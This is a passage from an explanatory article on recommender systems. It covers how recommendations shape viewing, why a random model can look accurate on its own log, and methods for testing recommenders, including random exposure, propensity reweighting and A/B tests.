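|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| User whom Netflix targets | 16 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 |

The full difference is about 29 in 1,000, from 1 to 30. Selection accounts for 15 of this (from 1 to 16) and exposure for 2 (from 1 to 3). Targeting accounts for the remaining 12, because a recommendation adds 14 for targeted users and 2 for average users.

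Exposure and targeting together make up 48.7% of the difference. Neither would occur without the recommendation, so their sum measures how far recommendations fulfil their own predictions. In the example, a recommendation nearly doubles a targeted user's chance of watching, from 16 to 30 in 1,000. Zielnicki and colleagues instead emphasize that selection and targeting together account for about 93% of the difference, which they take as evidence that Netflix is good at finding the right users.

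The targeting share also depends on the form of the model. Each title's bonus is the same for all users, so the model cannot identify people who are unusually easy to persuade. Targeted users respond more strongly mainly because they already like the title more, as with the documentary above. Zielnicki and colleagues advise readers to interpret the results with this simplification in mind.

The shares would also differ under another recommendation system. With matrix factorisation, an older method that predicts tastes from patterns in who watched what, exposure would matter almost as much as selection or targeting. If Netflix recommended titles at random, there would be no targeting, and exposure would account for most of the difference.

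#### What other recommendations would do

The researchers also simulated how often people would watch anything on Netflix with other recommendation systems. Random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16%, recommending the most popular titles to everyone by 12%, and matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, by 4%. The 16% compares random recommendations with Netflix's current ones, not with having none. In that simulation, the "continue watching" row stayed the same and people could still search for titles. The researchers think these losses are probably underestimates, because people would trust a worse system less and follow its suggestions less often.

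Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor but has no current stake. Netflix benefits from the conclusion that its system mostly helps people find what suits them. The division into three shares also comes from the researchers' model, not directly from the experiment. But the paper's finding that recommendations have a large effect on what people watch fits earlier research. The paper cites eight studies, including ones on YouTube, Spotify and Google News, in which people consumed more with personalised recommendations than with non-personalised ones.

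### Predictions that viewers can see

Some platforms show people a prediction of how much they will like something, often as a star rating. People may then rate it closer to that prediction than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this anchoring, a tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), tested whether seeing a predicted rating changes how people rate films they have already rated. Participants who rated a film again without seeing a prediction mostly gave the same rating as before. Others saw a "predicted" rating that the researchers had set one point above or below their original rating, and their new ratings tended to shift in the direction of the prediction.

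These participants were rating films from memory, so the number might have affected only what they remembered. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore asked people to rate something they had just watched for the first time. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same 24-minute episode of a little-known comedy series and rated it from 1 to 5. A control group of 29 saw no prediction. The rest saw a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from a recommendation system.

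People also saw the rating at different times, some before the episode and some afterwards. Some of those who saw it beforehand read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its rating was tentative. This let the researchers check whether people reacted only to the number or also to how reliable they thought it was.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three experiments in which people's ratings moved towards the predictions they were shown. In one, the researchers raised or lowered the predictions of a working recommendation system. In another, people rated jokes, and each person saw predictions that the researchers had altered by different amounts. The effect grew roughly in line with the size of the alteration. The researchers could also separate the effect of the number itself from the effect of how reliable people thought the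 system was.

The researchers chose the numbers, so better predictions of people's tastes cannot explain these results. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that ratings influenced this way can make a system look more accurate than it is and then become data for its later predictions. They add that someone could use the effect to manipulate the system.

The two channels can also overlap, because viewers may take a film's prominent placement as a sign that it is good. Zielnicki and colleagues cite an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which tested whether recommendations work only by making people aware of films. It found that recommendations also work by giving people information about a film's quality.

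Researchers often use ratings from MovieLens to develop and compare recommendation systems. Harper (2015) cautions that users rate only the films the site shows them, and that the predicted ratings displayed there influence the ratings they give. The site's predictions can therefore affect both which films get rated and how highly they are rated.

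## Why a random recommender can look accurate

A model that predicts at random contains no information about viewers or videos. But if a platform uses its predictions to arrange the page, they can still match what people go on to watch.

Suppose a viewer would watch any of four videos for 5 minutes if they were placed equally well. The model randomly assigns them predictions of 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes, and the platform gives better places to the videos with higher predictions. The watch time then follows the response function R(p) = 1 + 0.8p, where p is the predicted watch time in minutes.

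| Video | Random prediction | Minutes watched, placed by prediction | Error | Minutes watched, equal places | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |

When the platform places the videos by prediction, the mean absolute error is 0.4 minutes and the correlation between prediction and watch time is 1. When it gives the videos equal places, the error is 2 minutes and the correlation is undefined because the watch times don't vary. With a little random variation across many viewers, the correlation would be about 0.

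The model could have assigned the same four numbers in 24 different ways. Each assignment would have produced an error of 0.4 minutes and a correlation of 1 on the log it generated, even though the 24 sets of predictions contradict one another.

A correct model can even have a larger measured error than the random one. Predicting 5 minutes for every video is exactly right when the places are equal. But on the random model's log, that prediction has a mean error of 1.6 minutes, four times that of the random model. An engineer who compared the two on that log would keep the random model.

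### When tastes differ

Viewers do like some videos more than others, and chance events such as a phone call also affect how long they watch. A more general formula for watch time, W, is:

W = T + bp + e

Here T is the part that depends on the viewer's taste, p is the prediction, b is the slope of the response and e is noise. T replaces the constant a in the response function, but can differ from video to video. Because the predictions are random, p is independent of both T and e.

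The correlation between p and W is their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. T and e contribute nothing to the covariance, so it equals b times the variance of p:

Cov(p, W) = bσₚ²

The variance of watch time is the sum of its three independent parts:

Var(W) = b²σₚ² + σ_T² + σₑ²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

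Correlation = bσₚ / √(b²σₚ² + σ_T² + σₑ²)

Suppose b is 0.8 and the standard deviations are 2 minutes for the predictions, 1 for taste and 1 for noise. The correlation is then 1.6 / √(2.56 + 1 + 1), or about 0.75.

A model that measured taste perfectly but had no influence on placement would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, because it could not predict the noise. The random model's correlation is higher. If the platform also used the perfect model to place videos, that model's correlation would rise to about 0.87.

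The random model also looks accurate when measured by squared error. If the average prediction matches the average watch time, the random model's mean squared error on its own log is 2.16, compared with 4.56 for predicting the average every time. With equal places, the random model's error is 6, and predicting the average gives an error of 2.

### Four premises

These results depend on four premises:

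- The platform's placement follows the prediction.
- Placement has a strong effect on watch time.
- The predictions are on the same scale as that effect.
- The score uses the log that the model's own placements produced.

In the standard account of recommendation, placement follows prediction almost by definition. Working systems usually adjust the ranking afterwards, for example to meet marketing requirements, as Castells and Jannach note in *Recommender Systems* (2023). If such adjustments halved the slope to 0.4, the correlation in the example would fall to 0.49, or lower if they also added variation unrelated to the predictions.

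The effect of placement depends on which outcome the model predicts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed an experiment in which 14,000 people could sample and download songs. They found that other people's choices influenced which songs a person sampled, partly through the songs' placement, but not whether the person then downloaded them.

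In the bread-baking example, putting the video first affected whether the viewer started it but not how long they watched. Placement can therefore make random predictions of whether people will start a video look more accurate without doing the same for random predictions of how long they will watch. The Netflix estimates also mainly concern whether people choose to watch.

If the platform only sorts by the predictions, their scale affects the error but not the correlation. Random predictions of 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes would still have a correlation of 1 with watch time, but their mean error would be 45 minutes. If placement depends on the size of each prediction, predictions that barely differ have little effect. When the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes instead of 2, the correlation in the general example falls from 0.75 to 0.27. But an engineer could easily get the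 scale about right without knowing anything about taste, by shuffling last month's watch times and using them as this month's predictions.

The random model would fail a test on an older log if a different model had placed the videos. Those placements would be unrelated to the random predictions, so the correlation would be about 0. The score would improve only after release, when the platform started to act on the predictions.

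Good scores on a model's own data can also hide the model's influence on outcomes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a predictor can influence outcomes and pass every test of calibration within groups of similar cases, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. Somebody looking only at the resulting data might conclude that such a predictor has no influence and is "just a great predictor".

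Suppose placement affects clicks so strongly that the chance of a click always equals the predicted chance. A model that predicts 50% for every video is then perfectly calibrated, since people click on half of them, but its predictions don't distinguish between the videos. Predictions of 0% for some videos and 100% for the others would also be calibrated, and they would predict every click correctly. The random model in the four-video example, by contrast, separates the videos perfectly on its log, but only because of where the platform put them.

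### Retraining on the log

Engineers regularly retrain recommendation models on new data. Whether retraining corrects a poor initial model depends on how the system uses the predictions to place items.

If the response is gradual, the effect of the random initial predictions fades with retraining. A model retrained on the four-video log predicts 2.6, 4.2, 5.8 and 7.4 minutes. When the platform acts on these predictions, the response function gives watch times of 3.08, 4.36, 5.64 and 6.92 minutes. Video D's prediction started 3 minutes above the correct value of 5, and each round of retraining reduces the gap by a fifth, to 2.4 minutes, then 1.92, then 1.54. After ten rounds, the gap is about 0.3 minutes.

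Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that covers this case. If the data change little enough when the model changes, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, which does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces. Each round multiplies the distance to that stable model by at most a fixed factor, here 0.8.

But suppose the platform only sorts the videos, so that first place always leads to 7.4 minutes of viewing, second place to 5.8, third to 4.2 and last to 2.6. The retrained model still ranks D highest, so D gets first place and the viewer watches it for 7.4 minutes again. Retraining has removed the last 0.4 minutes of error, so the predictions are now exactly right, but it has kept the random order. Any of the 24 possible orders would be stable in the same way. The theorem doesn't apply, because a tiny change in two nearly equal predictions can swap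 the two videos and change their watch times by 1.6 minutes.

Real differences in taste can break this pattern if they are large enough. D gains 1.6 minutes from its higher place, so the viewer's preference for C has to outweigh that. If C is 1 minute more appealing than D, it stays in second place indefinitely, but if it is 2 minutes more appealing, it moves to the top after one round of retraining.

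Most platforms probably fall between the two cases. Each page is sorted, but a video competes with different videos on different viewers' pages, so a slightly lower prediction moves it out of first place on some pages but not others. Its average exposure across many viewers therefore changes more gradually than in the sorted example.

*DPR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how one model's choices affect the next model. A viewer responds to an item only if it interests them and they see it, so the chance of a response is the product of those two probabilities. Suppose one video would interest 40% of viewers but the platform shows it to 10%, while another would interest 20% and the platform shows it to 50%. The first gets responses from 4% of viewers and the second from 10%. A model that treats every missing response as a lack of interest will rank the second video higher, and the platform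 will then show it to even more people.

Xu and colleagues warn that this bias builds up over successive rounds and hides how well the trained model performs. They also replaced some of the usual training data with data from randomised exposure. Recommendations improved at first, then got worse as the share of random data grew. They attribute the decline to the loss of useful effects of past exposure, which can, for instance, reflect a current fashion in clothes.

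In simulations, repeated retraining has lasting effects on which items become popular. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), simulated customers of an online shop buy from recommendations, and the recommender periodically retrains on their purchases. With most of the recommenders tested, individual customers bought a wider range of products, but purchases overall became concentrated on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar model to shopping and music data. Concentration often increased there too, although the result depended on the recommender and the type of product.

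These simulations start from ordinary recommenders, so they don't test whether a random order would persist. Their results also depend on assumptions about how often people follow recommendations. Experiments with people give more direct evidence of what happens after an arbitrary prediction.

### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave people a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take only Box B or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told each participant that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take only Box B and nothing if it had predicted they would take both.

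In the last of the four studies, 201 people made this choice five times, seeing the prediction and their earnings after each round. No AI was making predictions. The prediction was always "only Box B" for 100 participants and "both boxes" for the other 101, whatever they had chosen before.

Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds. The only clear improvement was in the group predicted to take both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for about 69% of them. Accuracy in the other group showed no significant trend and, judging from the overall figure, ended at about 49%.

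Naito and Shirado consider this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their view, people who believe that an AI can predict them start to reason differently about their own choices. But the prediction also determined how much each choice paid:

| Fixed prediction | Pay for taking only Box B | Pay for taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $4 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

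A simpler explanation is that people learned from their earnings. Those in the "both boxes" group who took only Box B got nothing, and many switched. In the other group, the same choice paid $3, so people had less reason to switch.

This explanation works only if people mainly react to whether their last choice paid off. Taking both boxes earned an extra dollar in both groups, so people who worked out the full payoff table would have switched to taking both boxes whichever group they were in, and accuracy in the "only Box B" group would have fallen. Participants' stated beliefs also fit learning from pay better than growing trust in the AI. On average, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 57.6%, and that estimate did not change significantly over the rounds.

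Naito and Shirado's account has more support from the people who did not switch. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B, twice the 15.3% who did so in an earlier study where a random device filled the box. However, these were separate studies, and participants in the earlier one chose only once. The five-round study had no group with a random device, because the researchers thought such a device could not convey a steady expectation without deceiving people. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of believing in a predictor from the effect of the money.

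Under either explanation, the predictions became more accurate even though they contained no information about the participants. If people were learning from their pay, the experiment closely resembles the video platform, where a system acts on a prediction and so changes what people get from each choice. The effect was much weaker than in the four-video example. In the last round, the correlation between the fixed predictions and people's choices was about 0.2.

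### False popularity in a music market

A false ranking of songs is a closer parallel to a video page. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, set up a website where 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. This is a harder test than a random ranking because it puts the best songs at the bottom.

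For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking as a whole did not come true, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. The inversion also made songs' popularity match their appeal less closely.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can overtake a more popular one. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. The second group makes the better option more popular, which leads others to choose it too.

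*Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* reports an earlier experiment with 14,341 participants that used the real download counts. When participants were more strongly exposed to one another's choices, the gap between hits and failures widened and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs still rarely did badly.

A false ranking thus seems to affect exceptional songs less than ordinary ones. In the formula for watch time, a wider range of quality means a larger standard deviation for taste. Raising that standard deviation from 1 minute to 3 lowers the random model's correlation from 0.75 to 0.45. The random model looks most accurate when the videos are about equally appealing, as in the four-video example.

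False low scores may also be less persistent than false high ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 website comments. They randomly gave some comments an extra positive vote, some an extra negative vote and others neither. Comments that started with a positive vote were more likely to get further positive votes. Those that started with a negative vote attracted more votes of both kinds, and their final scores did not differ significantly from those of the untouched comments.

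In both the music market and the comments experiment, people could still find items with false low scores and correct those scores. A video platform that gives a good video a low prediction may not show it at all, and then viewers cannot correct the prediction.

### Accuracy without the watch time

The random model can match a good model's accuracy, but it doesn't produce as much watch time. The straight-line formula doesn't show this difference because a better place adds the same number of minutes to any video, so the four videos get 20 minutes of viewing in total, whatever their order.

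Moving a video to a better place on the page usually adds more watch time if the viewer likes the video. In the bread example, moving to first place multiplied the expected watch time by 1.6. Suppose the four places on a page multiply watch time by 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and that in an average place a viewer would watch four videos for 8, 6, 4 and 2 minutes. A good model predicts those times correctly and puts the videos in that order, so the viewer watches for 12.8 + 7.2 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 24 minutes. If the model instead assigns the same four predictions to the videos at random, the viewer watches for 20 minutes per page on average.

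Both models have a mean absolute error of 2 minutes. The good model's largest error is on the best video. It predicts 8 minutes, but the viewer watches for 12.8 because the video is in first place. The good model does have a higher correlation, at 0.98 compared with 0.67. But an operator who has only the random model's log sees a respectable correlation of 0.67 and has no record of the 4 minutes lost.

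The random order reduces viewing time by a sixth in this example. The multipliers are invented, but in Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation for Netflix, random recommendations reduced viewing by a similar amount, 16%. Salganik and Watts found that the inverted ranking in the music market also reduced total downloads, even though the false popularity became real for most songs.

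## How to test a recommender's predictions

A predicted watch time can estimate how long a person would watch a video in a fixed place on the page, such as an average one, or how long the person watches it in the place the prediction leads to. The model predicted 5 minutes for the bread video. The watch time was 3 minutes in the fixed place and 4.8 minutes in the place the prediction led to.

A model's own log only records how viewers responded to each item in the place that the prediction led to. In the four-video example, two different viewers could have produced the random model's log. One likes all the videos equally but watches those near the top for longer. The other would watch the videos for 2.6, 4.2, 5.8 and 7.4 minutes wherever they appeared. Because their logs are identical, no accuracy score computed from the log can distinguish them, and the mean error is 0.4 minutes for both.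 If all the videos were placed equally, the mean error would be 2 minutes for the first viewer and still 0.4 for the second.

*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that an evaluation should estimate the error a model would have if every user had seen every item. Its example is a machine-learning researcher who has a 90% chance of seeing a paper in her own field and a 60% chance of seeing one in physics. She cites 80% of the papers she sees in either field, so she cites 72% of all machine-learning papers and 48% of all physics papers. When scored against her actual citations, a model that correctly predicts 80% for both fields looks badly wrong about physics, while one that predicts 72% and 48% looks perfect.

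Engineers can't answer either question with the usual score when a model is not yet in use. They compute that score on the log of the model they want to replace, so the watch times come from the old model's placements. *Impression Share Prediction* (2026) points out that standard scores take the logged exposure as given, although exposure will shift once the new model is in use.

### Showing videos at random

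The most direct way to estimate watch time in a fixed place is to ignore the model on a small share of visits, say 1 in 100, and fill the page with candidates in random order. The platform still stores the predictions it would have used, but a high prediction no longer gets a video a better place. If the platform compared the random model's predictions with average watch times over many such visits, it would find a mean error of 2 minutes, as with equal places, and a correlation of about 0.

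KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, contains a log of this kind. For some requests, the platform replaced a randomly chosen video in the recommended list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of the length of normally recommended videos but only 13% of randomly inserted ones. The ranking of content categories changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two logs and seven of the ten most-watched categories in common.

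Zhang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap between 34% and 13% comes from placement. Both logs contain the same people and videos, but normally the platform also matches videos to the people most likely to enjoy them, and the dataset doesn't record where on the list each video appeared. The figures do show how badly ordinary logs can overestimate what people would watch without the platform's selection.

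The main drawback of random exposure is that people watch less. If random pages reduce viewing by 16%, as in Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation for Netflix, showing them on 1% of visits reduces total watch time by 0.16%. That is about half the gain Wu and colleagues got at Kuaishou by improving the prediction model. Replacing a single video on a list, as Kuaishou did, should reduce viewing less per visit.

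Pinterest, a site where people save and organise images, started to use pages of randomly chosen images because its models had stopped improving. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reports that the site's first ranking model for related images made users over 30% more likely to save and click on results. That model was trained on logs from a time when no such model ranked the results. Over the following months, the logs came to cover only images that the model had ranked highly. When the engineers trained a new model with the same inputs on the latest logs, it performed no better than the one already in use.

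They suspected that the images in the training data no longer resembled the full range of images a model has to rank. They therefore used a small percentage of traffic to show randomly selected candidates in random order, and limited how often any one user saw these pages. Models trained on this smaller dataset did better than models trained on the ordinary logs, though the account doesn't say by how much. The account is about training, but the same random pages can be used for testing.

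Random exposure only tests the items it includes. Pinterest drew its random images from those its system had already picked as candidates, so a good image it never picked remained untested. Results for individual videos are also imprecise. Suppose a platform has a million visits and, on 1% of them, shows a page of ten videos chosen at random from a pool of 10,000. It collects 100,000 watch times, which is plenty for scoring the model overall, but only about ten for each video.

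### Reweighting the log

Ordinary logs are much larger, and engineers can partly correct them by giving more weight to videos that the old model rarely showed. In inverse propensity scoring, they divide each outcome by the video's propensity, which is the probability that the old model would show it.

Suppose a page has room for one video, and the old model picks A with a probability of 90% and B with a probability of 10%. In 1,000 visits, it shows A 900 times, for a mean watch time of 4 minutes, and B 100 times, for a mean of 6. The overall mean is 4.2 minutes. To estimate the mean if the platform had always shown B, engineers divide the watch time on each visit with B by 0.1, add up the results and divide by the total number of visits:

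(100 × 6 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 6 minutes

The estimate for always showing A is (900 × 4 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 4 minutes.

The estimate for B comes from only 100 visits. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the estimate's standard error is about 5/√100 = 0.5 minutes, compared with 0.17 for A. If the old model had shown B only 10 times, each of those visits would count 100 times and the standard error would be about 1.6 minutes. If the old model had never shown B, there would be no estimate.

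The calculation also assumes that the old model had a 10% chance of showing B on every visit. That would be wrong if half the visits came from fans of B's subject and the model was more likely to show B to them.

| Visitors | Visits | Chance of seeing B | Visits with B | Mean minutes on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 500 | 18% | 90 | 6.5 |
| Others | 500 | 2% | 10 | 1.5 |

The log still has 100 visits with B, with a mean of 6 minutes. With the correct probabilities, the estimate for always showing B is (90 × 6.5 / 0.18 + 10 × 1.5 / 0.02) / 1,000 = 4 minutes. Using 10% for everyone would have given 6 minutes, which is 50% too high.

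The same weights can correct an accuracy score. Suppose everyone watches A for exactly 4 minutes and B for exactly 6. A model that predicts 4 minutes for both has a mean error of 0.2 minutes on the log, because few of the logged visits include B. Weighting the visits as if people saw A and B equally often raises the mean error to 1 minute.

To estimate watch time in a fixed place, engineers need the probability that the video appeared there. Reweighting by that probability would expose the random model only if the model draws new numbers on every visit. Each video then has a 25% chance of each place, and the weighted results would show that people watch all four videos equally. If the model drew its numbers once and kept them, video D is always first. Its chance of any other place is zero, so engineers can't use the log to estimate how long people would watch it there.

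The probabilities are most reliable when the platform sets them itself. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this to test models that choose the artwork or preview clip for a title. On a small share of traffic, a randomised system picks the image or clip and records the exact probability of each pick. Kong and colleagues consider these recorded probabilities the main reason their offline scores track the results of live tests. They warn that Netflix's ordinary logs make a new model's performance look too low whenever it disagrees with the model in use.

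### When four films decide the winner

Researchers who use public datasets usually have to estimate the probabilities, which makes the correction much less reliable. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) examined how this affects comparisons between models. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that appears in several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

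One comparison trained two standard methods, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) and weighted matrix factorisation (WMF), on 80% of a million MovieLens ratings and tested them on the other 20%. Each model received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when it ranked films that a user liked nearer the top. The researchers divided the test ratings into two groups by each film's estimated exposure.

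| Test ratings | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| All 200,018 | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| 197,600 ratings of 3,445 less exposed films | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| 2,418 ratings of the 4 most exposed films | 0.695 | 0.418 |

BPR scores higher than WMF overall, although WMF is better on 99% of the ratings. All the differences are statistically significant, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem. The proposed remedy is to score each group separately, then average the scores, with each group weighted by its number of ratings. WMF then scores higher, at 0.351 to BPR's 0.344.

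This is a loose case of Simpson's paradox, because in a strict one the same model would win in both groups. MovieLens also has no ratings of randomly chosen films to show which model is better, so Jadidinejad and colleagues used a Yahoo! music dataset in which 5,400 users had also rated ten songs chosen at random. On the usual test, BPR beat ordinary matrix factorisation by 0.270 to 0.266, but only because of five heavily exposed songs. On the random songs, matrix factorisation won by 0.172 to 0.169. The difference is tiny but statistically significant, and matrix factorisation also won on the usual test for the other 995 songs.

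They then ranked 104 models by their scores on the random ratings and checked how well each offline method reproduced that ranking. They did this for the Yahoo! data and for Coat, a small dataset from a simulated coat shop. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Offline method | Yahoo! | Coat |
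|---|---|---|
| Unweighted test ratings | 0.622 | 0.202 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.644 | 0.225 |
| Separate scores for each exposure group | 0.710 | 0.283 |

Inverse propensity scoring was not significantly better than using unweighted ratings. The researchers had estimated each item's propensity from its popularity and assumed it was the same for every user. In the example with fans and other visitors, that assumption alone changed the result from 4 minutes to 6. The finding is therefore compatible with Netflix's good experience, which depends on recorded probabilities. Separate scores for the exposure groups did better, but they still ordered only about 64% of the pairs of models correctly on the Coat data.

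### A/B tests of total watch time

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old model or a new one and compares a result such as total watch time. The test measures the effect of using a model rather than the accuracy of its predictions, and it would work just as well for two systems that made no predictions.

The random model would usually lose such a test, because putting a viewer's favorite videos in the best places produces more watch time. But in the four-video example, the order doesn't affect total watch time. The random model would therefore tie with a model that correctly predicts 5 minutes for every video, and the platform still wouldn't know which predictions were right.

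Engineers at several companies test recommenders both offline, on existing data, and in live use. Liu and colleagues measured the error and ranking quality of their ByteDance watch-time model offline, then used live tests to measure watch time and how often people finished or skipped videos. A gain in one kind of test does not guarantee a gain in the other. Engineers at Pinterest compared the offline scores of several past ranking changes with their A/B test results. One type of offline score predicted clicks very well, but the engineers had difficulty predicting how often people would save images, the result they most wanted to improve.

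At Netflix, Kong and colleagues tested a single artwork model that replaced five separate ones, one for each image format. A version without information about what the images showed had estimated offline gains of 2.2% and 1.7% on two formats, but no significant effect in an A/B test. A version with that information had offline gains of up to 5.7% on one format and raised Netflix's main measure of discovery by 0.127%. Offline gains and discovery are different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. An engineer who relied on the offline gains alone might have released the version without image information.

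A/B tests are slow and need many users. They took days or weeks at Pinterest and at least four weeks for the Netflix artwork models. If the standard deviation of watch time across users is as large as the mean, then by the usual formula a test needs about 16 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% change.

The groups can also influence each other. Pinterest's system recorded which results people had liked and promoted them for everyone, so a successful experiment could improve the results the comparison group saw. It could also reinsert popular results that an experimental model had dropped, which hid the harm bad models did. Such interference is much harder to avoid in a traffic app, where both groups of drivers share the roads.

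### Asking people before they choose

A platform can also ask people what they expect to like before it influences their choice. A random model's predictions would have about zero correlation with these answers, regardless of how the platform later used the predictions.

From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they would rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these guesses with the ratings members gave after watching the films. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, and MovieLens's predictions had a correlation of 0.34. Recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings reached 0.54 to 0.59. MovieLens's predictions had the lowest correlation even though the site displays them next to films, which could have pulled members' ratings towards the predictions.

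The members' advantage was smaller in predicting which of two films the same person would rate higher. Their guesses were right 72% of the time, MovieLens's predictions 56%, and the trained recommenders' 64% to 67%. The difference between the members and the trained recommenders was not statistically significant.

Asking members for guesses yields little usable data. Of 3.0 million prompts, 98.8% got no response. Members made 26,020 guesses, but only 551, from 277 people, were followed by a usable rating. The sample is also selective, since it includes only films that people went on to rate, and 445 of the 551 guesses were about films in MovieLens's own top hundred for that member.

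Guessing a rating might also influence the rating a person later gives. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 guesses about films that members said they had not seen but had rated at least 30 days earlier. The guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with those earlier ratings and could not have affected them, although a vague memory of the film might have affected the guess. Earlier experiments on MovieLens found that recommendations change what people expect to like, so the platform can influence expectations too. Star ratings also do not measure how many minutes somebody will watch.

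### Separating a prediction from the tastes behind it

An operator who knew how strongly predictions affect watch time could estimate how a new model would change it before releasing the model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang, examines when a log contains enough information to measure the effect of predictions.

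A prediction's effect is hard to measure because most models are deterministic, meaning they always give the same prediction for the same inputs. Suppose a viewer who watched x hours of cooking programmes last week will watch the bread video for 2x + 0.5p minutes, where p is the predicted watch time. The old model always predicts p = 2x, so every viewer watches for 3x minutes. At least three explanations fit this log perfectly, but they imply different watch times under a new model that predicts p = 4x.

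| Explanation of watch time | Under the old model | Under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Only taste matters: 3x | 3x | 3x |
| Both matter: 2x + 0.5p | 3x | 4x |
| Only the prediction matters: 1.5p | 3x | 6x |

More data of the same kind would not help, because the log contains no two viewers with the same x and different predictions. The paper proves that the effect of a deterministic model's predictions can't be identified without further assumptions, and describes three situations in which it can be.

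The effect of a prediction on watch time is easiest to estimate when the predictions contain some randomness. Suppose two viewers have the same input x, but the model predicts 4 minutes for one and 6 for the other. If the second viewer's expected watch time is 1 minute longer, the slope is 0.5, meaning each additional predicted minute adds half a minute of watch time.

Another case is when the prediction depends on taste in a more complicated way than watch time directly does. If the model predicts p = x + x², watch time is 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of taste is a straight line can conclude that the x² term comes from the prediction, with a slope of 0.5. That conclusion is wrong if the direct effect is curved.

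Researchers can also identify the effect when a model gives only a few distinct predictions. Suppose it predicts 2 minutes for viewers with less than 3 hours of cooking programmes and 6 minutes for everyone else. Viewers just below and just above 3 hours have almost the same tastes, but their watch times differ by about 0.5 × 4 = 2 minutes. This method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 3 hours, and that the prediction adds the same amount for viewers with different tastes.

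The researchers tested these results on US census data about income, to which they had added an influence of predictions. When the model was deterministic and none of the three conditions held, a program that used the old predictions as an input attributed everything to them, as in the table's last explanation, and did worse than a program that ignored them. Under each of the three conditions, using the old predictions as an input removed the extra error, and even a small amount of randomness was enough.

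All of this requires platforms to record their predictions, which few public datasets include. The theory also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else.

The random model fully meets the condition of randomness because its predictions are unrelated to taste. A straight line fitted to watch time against prediction therefore has a slope equal to b, the strength of the response, which is 0.8 in the four-video example. A tester can use the log that made the random model look accurate to measure how much the platform's use of predictions changes watch time, but not to learn which videos the viewer prefers.

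An operator can calculate the error caused by ignoring this influence. If b is 0.8 and a new model's predictions differ from the old ones by 2 minutes, watch times shift by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes. A model that had learned watch times perfectly from the old log would then have a mean squared error 1.6² = 2.56 higher than before.

### Current practice

Most academic research still tests recommenders on existing logs, although *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) says this method neglects exposure bias, feedback loops and the influence of recommendations on what people do later. The survey attributes the method's dominance largely to most academics' lack of access to a live platform. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) adds that offline tests are far cheaper than live ones and can be used first to eliminate weak models.

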